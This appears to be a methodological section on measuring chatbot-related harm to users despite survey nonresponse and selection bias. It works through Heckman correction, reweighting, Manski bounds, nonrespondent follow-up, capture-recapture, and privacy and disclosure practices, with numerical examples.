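Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model in every analysis of the chats, with length of use, gender, age and relationship status in the selection equation. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, reports the same equation in its tables. All four variables also appear in the main models of well-being, so the selection equation has no variable that those models exclude. It also omits intensity and comfort with disclosure, two of the strongest predictors of donation.

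Without an excluded variable, the model can separate the effect of selection from the effects of age, gender and the other predictors only because the inverse Mills ratio is nonlinear. Over a modest range of donation rates, such as 14% to 31%, the ratio is almost linear. The correction then depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed, so it deserves little confidence.

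The regression tables give only corrected coefficients for the donors, so readers can't see what the correction changed. An earlier version of the study, with 244 donors, allows a rough check. Among all 1,131 participants, each additional unit of intensity was associated with well-being 0.26 to 0.29 points higher. Among donors, after correction, it was associated with well-being 0.08 points lower, a result that was not statistically significant. A perfect correction should have brought the donors' result close to the full-sample one, so the gap casts some doubt on the correction, although chance could explain part of it and the models also measured companionship differently.

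The study's main finding depends much less on the correction. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and this result appeared in both the full survey and the donated chats. But the full survey includes no minors and nobody outside Prolific, and the Heckman model can't correct for those gaps because it addresses only the step from survey to donation. The model also can't establish cause. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* suggests an effect, but unhappy people may turn to companions more often, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

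A future study could include an excluded variable at little cost. If the researchers had randomly offered $10 to some participants and $40 to others, they could have compared the well-being of donors in the two groups. They could then have tested the corrected estimates against the survey answers of all 1,131 people.

### Reweighting the effect found in a trial

Researchers can also use weights to apply the result of a randomized experiment to a different population. Epidemiologists call this transporting the result, and *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* treats the UK Biobank weights as an example of it. In its simplest form, researchers estimate the effect separately in each group and average the effects by the groups' shares of the target population:

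population effect = sum of (group's share of the population × effect in the group)

In the earlier example of a misleading experiment, daily chatbot use appeared slightly beneficial because only 1% of the volunteers were vulnerable, compared with 5% of all users. Chatbot use increased distress by 0.4 standard deviations among vulnerable users and reduced it by 0.01 among everyone else. Weighting these effects by each group's share of all users gives the correct average, a small increase in distress of 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × (−0.01) = 0.0105 standard deviations.

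This works only if the chatbot affects vulnerable volunteers in the same way as it affects vulnerable people who don't volunteer. The experiment must also record who is vulnerable and include enough vulnerable people. In an experiment with 2,000 volunteers, only about 20 would be vulnerable, with 10 in each group. The 95% interval for the effect on them would run from about −0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the researchers would not know whether the chatbot helped or hurt vulnerable volunteers.

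If the experiment includes no vulnerable users, weighting cannot correct the estimate. The weight for that group would be its share of the population divided by zero, and there is no measured effect to weight. If the missing effect is 0.4, the population average is 0.0105. If it is zero, the average is −0.0095, and the chatbot appears slightly beneficial. The experiment provides no basis for choosing between these figures. Similarly, reweighting the Therabot trial could not show how the chatbot affects people with active psychosis, because the trial excluded them.

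Researchers may not notice that a group is absent, because their software will still produce an estimate. They could reweight the sample from Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment to match all American ChatGPT users on age, sex and education, and every combination of those traits might include at least one participant. But every participant had to agree to stop using AI for $40 a week, so the reweighted estimate would describe only users willing to do that.

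## Bounding and re-measuring what the missing could change

Weights and selection models give a single corrected figure whose accuracy depends on their assumptions. Researchers can also report how much the missing people could change an estimate, or go back and question some of those people.

The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds, which need no assumption about the people who did not answer. In the invented survey of 1,000,000 users, 96,000 people answered and 230 of them (0.24%) reported harm. The true prevalence is 0.02% (230 in 1,000,000) if the chatbot harmed none of the other 904,000 users, and 90.4% if it harmed all of them. This range includes the actual figure, 0.39%, but is so wide that it rules out almost no plausible estimate.

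The range is as wide as the nonresponse rate, so inviting more users would not narrow it. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to an election poll. In the summer of 2024, 1,532 American voters answered a New York Times/Siena College poll, about 1.4% of those called. The usual calculation gives Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. With no assumption about the 98.6% who did not answer, the estimate becomes 50.1%, with a margin of 49.3 points. Weighting by age or education would not narrow this range.

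The 50.1% is the midpoint of the range. Dominitz and Manski prefer the midpoint as a single estimate because it limits the largest possible error. The midpoint makes no sense for a rare harm, since it would be 45% in the invented survey. Researchers should report both ends of the range instead.

### Narrowing the range with a multiplier

To get a useful range, researchers have to assume something about the nonrespondents. A simple way is to state a multiplier, which is the rate of harm among nonrespondents divided by the rate among respondents:

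prevalence = respondents' rate × [response rate + (1 − response rate) × multiplier]

With a multiplier of 3, the invented survey gives 0.24% × (0.096 + 0.904 × 3), or 0.67%. The table shows the range under several assumptions.

| Assumption about nonrespondents | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 90.4% |
| The chatbot harmed at most 5% of them | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| Multiplier between 0.6 and 3 | 0.15% | 0.67% |
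| Multiplier between 1 and 3 | 0.24% | 0.67% |
| Multiplier of exactly 1 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Researchers who publish 0.24% without comment are making the assumption in the last row, which is the strongest of the five. The true multiplier in the example is 1.7.

*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) works through a prevalence survey with one unknown of this kind and points out that the survey's answers contain no information about the unknown's value. The researchers have to choose a range for it and then allow for sampling error at both ends. For multipliers of 1 to 3, allowing for sampling error widens the result from 0.24–0.67% to about 0.21–0.76%.

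### What could justify a multiplier

Some evidence comes from studies that looked up nonrespondents in medical records. Mars, Cornish and colleagues (2016), in *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response*, did this for members of a long-running British study who had received a questionnaire about self-harm at age 16. Hospitals had admitted 2.0% of the nonrespondents for self-harm, compared with 1.2% of the respondents, a multiplier of 1.7. But the comparison covers only people who had consented to have their records used, so it leaves out some of those least willing to share information.

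The Danish and Norwegian participation rates described earlier suggest a wider range for the multiplier in the invented survey. It would be about 3 if everyone harmed had a psychotic disorder and was as underrepresented as patients with psychotic disorders were in Næstved. It would be about 0.6 if everyone harmed had bipolar disorder and was as overrepresented as patients with bipolar disorder were in the Norwegian interview study.

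A range of multipliers that starts at 1 rules out harmed people being more likely to answer. In the earlier example, where 30% of harmed users answered and the survey found a harm rate of 1.16%, multipliers of 1 to 3 would give a range of 1.16% to 3.2%, far above the true figure of 0.39%.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a cautious assumption about direction can fail. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults to a survey about work during the 2020 lockdown and matched everyone invited, including nonparticipants, to official records, so the estimates could be checked. About 47% took part. The worst-case bounds on the employment rate before the lockdown were 30% and 83%, and the rate in the records was 57%.

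The researchers had also randomly varied people's chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. People who took part only because of a better chance were more likely to have had a job than those who took part for nothing. The plausible assumption that people who never took part were even more likely to have had one narrowed the range, but the true employment rate fell outside it. Similar assumptions failed for all five of the other outcomes tested. A Heckman model, which extends the same kind of trend, put employment at 83%.

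Dutz and colleagues suggest that the survey had two kinds of nonparticipants. Some saw the invitation and declined, perhaps because they were busy at work. Others never saw it and may have had weaker ties to work than the participants. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so a trend based on reluctant people gave wrong estimates for those who never saw the invitation. A model that separated the two groups was more accurate.

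A chatbot company can often tell who opened an invitation, so researchers could set separate multipliers for nonrespondents who opened it and those who did not. Suppose 600,000 of the 904,000 nonrespondents never opened the invitation and 304,000 opened it but did not answer. With multipliers of 0.5 to 2 for the first group and 1 to 4 for the second, the estimate ranges from 0.17% to 0.60%.

### Who should choose the multiplier

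The estimate depends largely on the choice of multiplier. A chatbot company would benefit from a low one, and a lawyer suing the company from a high one. It would be better for a panel of clinicians, survey statisticians and people who have been through a chatbot-related crisis to agree on a range and publish its reasons before anyone sees the results. Readers who disagree can then put their own value into the formula.

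Researchers can also work backwards from a decision. If a regulator would act once a chatbot harmed more than 0.5% of its users, the invented survey's 0.24% would lead to the wrong decision only if the multiplier were above 2.2. It is easier to settle whether a multiplier that high is plausible than whether the survey is "representative".

*Bounding MrP* (2026), which applies bounds to estimates of regional public opinion, treats the width of a range as information, although some researchers avoid bounds because the ranges look too wide to be useful. The wider the range, the more a single published figure depends on assumptions. According to the paper, one end of the range may also be enough for a policy question about the worst case. But bounds don't show which value inside them is most likely, so anyone who needs a single number still has to defend an assumption.

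### Pursuing a random sample of nonrespondents

Researchers can replace part of the assumption with data by going back to people who did not answer. Chasing all 904,000 would cost too much. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed drawing a random subsample of nonrespondents and putting all the effort into them. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, describes how American surveys have used the method, and Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, report a recent trial in Canada. The estimate combines the two groups according to their sizes:

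prevalence = response rate × respondents' rate + (1 − response rate) × rate in the follow-up

In the invented survey, the chatbot harmed 3,670 of the 904,000 nonrespondents, or 0.41%. If researchers complete 5,000 follow-up interviews, they should find about 20 cases. With exactly 20, the 95% interval runs from 0.24% to 0.62% for nonrespondents and from 0.24% to 0.58% for all users. The interval for all users is only slightly narrower than the range from multipliers of 1 to 3, but it comes from interviews instead of a guess. Halving its width would take about 20,000 interviews. The interviewers would also have to check every reported case, because a 1% rate of false "yes" answers would add 50 cases to the 20.

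Many nonrespondents refuse again when researchers follow up. In a Chicago survey of health and social life, interviewers got answers from 40% of the 465 nonrespondents they pursued. The National Survey of Family Growth also got answers from 40% in its second round, although it used its most productive interviewers and changed the payments. Wright and colleagues report that 26% of nonrespondents in the Dutch mental health survey described earlier agreed to a shorter questionnaire.

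At a 40% response rate, researchers would have to contact 12,500 people to complete about 5,000 interviews. If harmed and unharmed people refuse equally often, the estimate is still correct on average. But if harmed people answer at 20% and the others at 40%, the researchers find about 10 cases instead of 20, and their combined estimate is 0.21%, further from the truth than the original 0.24%. Without assumptions about the people who refused twice, the worst-case range still runs from 0.17% to 54%.

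The extra effort may also bring in the wrong people. In the 2004 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, second-round respondents were more likely than first-round ones to work full time, have a degree and earn a high income, which fits busy people better than distressed ones.

A second survey of nonrespondents can get a much higher response rate. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a follow-up to a mail survey that only 27% of people in one state and 39% in another had answered. Researchers drew 1,300 nonrespondents at random, paid them, and sent them a shorter questionnaire, which more than 90% answered. A chatbot study could copy this by asking nonrespondents five questions instead of fifty, but it would still miss people who can't respond at all, such as someone in hospital.

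### Counting from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many already have a mark. With two lists, the basic estimate is:

total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both

Suppose clinicians' notes in one region identify 200 people harmed by a chatbot, and the company's software flags 300. If 60 people are on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 300 / 60, or 1,000. Helpline contacts could supply a third list.

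The formula works only if being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Severe cases are more likely both to reach a hospital and to trigger a flag. If that raises the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate falls to 500. But people who confide in a chatbot instead of a doctor would appear on only one list, which could lower the overlap to 30 and raise the estimate to 2,000.

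Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, used three lists to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. The lists came from a field study, two treatment centres, and a crisis centre with a shelter, and contained 306 different people. The estimated total ranged from 272, fewer than the number already counted, to 880, depending on which lists they used and which links between lists they allowed for.

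The lists probably overlapped more than they would by chance, because the field study had begun with people chosen through treatment centres and syringe exchanges. When Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues assumed that being on one list multiplied the odds of being on another by between 1 and 10, the 95% interval was 454 to 1,284. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) notes that such positive links between lists are also common in human rights work, where they make estimates too low.

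Health records are also incomplete. In the Finnish study *Suicidal acts and thoughts among persons with psychotic disorders*, fewer than half of the participants who reported a suicide attempt had a recorded diagnosis of intentional self-harm.

Matching people across lists is harder still. French researchers could use capture–recapture in *Assessing the burden of osteoporosis and clinical fragility fractures* because they had linked survey answers to insurance claims. A hospital knows a patient's legal name, but a chatbot company may know only an email address. A helpline may know nothing about a caller. Every missed match shrinks the apparent overlap and raises the estimated total. If 60 people are on both lists but researchers recognize only 40, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Someone would also have to check the company's flags before treating them as cases of harm.

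In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) avoid the dependence problem by making one of the lists a simple random sample of the whole population. The other list then doesn't need to be representative. They used the method to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, combining hospitals' reports with a random sample of 200 patients whose records staff reviewed in full.

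On the invented platform, a list of 1,000 confirmed cases might come from clinics and relatives. If researchers assess a random sample of 10,000 accounts, they should find about 39 harmed users, 10 of them already on the list. The other 29 come from the 9,990 sampled users who are not on the list, so the 999,000 unlisted users should include about 2,900 cases. Adding the 1,000 known cases gives the correct total of 3,900. In Atlanta, staff could review a patient's records without an interview, but if some of the 10,000 chatbot users refuse to answer, the nonresponse problem returns.

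### A design that combines these methods

A company and an outside research team could combine most of these methods in one study. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) is a partial precedent. OpenAI surveyed heavy users and a comparison group, received 4,076 responses, and used software to detect emotional use in both groups' chats. The paper warns of selection bias in its survey.

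In the fuller design, an independent statistician draws 100,000 accounts at random from everyone who used the chatbot in the past year, including people who have since quit. The invitation describes a survey about everyday technology, so that it doesn't disproportionately attract people who have a story to tell about chatbots. If 9.6% answer, the researchers will have 9,600 responses. Inviting all 1,000,000 users would barely improve the final estimate, because most of the sampling error comes from the follow-up.

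The company then compares everyone who answered with everyone who did not, using behaviour it has already logged. It might find that 1% of responders but 3% of nonresponders used the chatbot between 2 and 5 a.m. on most nights. If the survey shows harm in 4% of these night users and 0.2% of other users, the difference in night use alone would make the harm rate among nonresponders about 1.3 times the rate among responders. The researchers can weight the survey results to correct for this difference, but they could not tell from the logs whether night users who answered were healthier than those who did not.

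Next, the researchers contact 12,500 randomly chosen nonresponders again, asking them five questions and offering a larger payment and a choice of text or phone. They record people they could not reach separately from people who declined.

Clinics and crisis services ask every new patient or caller the same questions about chatbots and invite those who report harm to join the study. These people must stay out of the prevalence calculation because adding them to the random sample would inflate the rate. But they provide enough severe cases to study how harm develops, which a random sample cannot.

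Clinic patients could also help researchers estimate the response rate of harmed people, which is the hardest unknown. If the first invitation had gone to all 1,000,000 users, researchers could ask 200 harmed patients for permission to check whether they had answered it. If 12 had, the response rate would be 6%, compared with 9.6% overall. The corrected prevalence would then be 0.24% × 9.6 / 6, or 0.38%. The 95% interval would be wide, roughly 0.22% to 0.73%. Harmed people who never reach a clinic may also respond at a different rate.

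The researchers would finish by publishing a range for each set of assumptions, with their preferred one marked and explained.

### Privacy, consent and cost

The main privacy risks are that the company learns which users say it harmed them, or that researchers read conversations the users thought were private. The study can avoid both if an independent organization holds the survey answers, the company holds the chats, and the two exchange only tables of counts, with small groups removed. A leak could still expose people, so the organization should delete the contact details once the follow-up ends.

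People who ignored the invitation never agreed to have their behaviour compared with that of others. Asking for permission would defeat the purpose, because most people missing from the survey would also be missing from the comparison. Most of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed did not share their chats, even for extra pay. An ethics board could reasonably allow a comparison of totals without individual consent if users received notice and could opt out. Matching a named person's account to medical records is much more intrusive and should require consent.

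Repeated contact can also become harassment, especially for someone who is paranoid, so researchers should treat an explicit "no" as final and follow up only with people who did not reply. Those who refused will still be missing from the data, and the published range has to allow for the answers they might have given.

At $5 for each first-round answer and $50 for each follow-up, the payments would total about $300,000, excluding the cost of interviewers. A cheaper study with 1,000 follow-ups would find only about four cases of a harm this rare, and the interval for all users would run from 0.12% to 0.95%. The cheaper study would work well for more common problems. If 10% of nonrespondents felt unable to stop using the chatbot, 1,000 interviews would measure that share to within about two percentage points. Researchers with a small budget should study common harms this way and leave rare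 ones to larger studies.

If a company refuses to take part, outside researchers could still follow up nonrespondents in a probability panel, but they would have no logs for comparison and would reach few people in crisis.

### What a study should disclose about missing people

Wright and colleagues could not establish, for 10 of the 16 national mental health surveys they reviewed, whether certain groups had been eligible. Chatbot studies could avoid this by reporting:

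- the target population, and which members of it had no chance of taking part, such as minors, former users and people who have died
- the exact wording of the invitation, where it appeared and what it paid
- how many people the researchers invited, failed to reach, screened out, lost to refusal or dropout, and removed during data cleaning, with reasons
- any known differences between the people in the final data and those missing from it
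- how many vulnerable users remain in the final data, and the results for them alone
- the range of estimates under stated assumptions about the missing people, who chose those assumptions and when, and how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion
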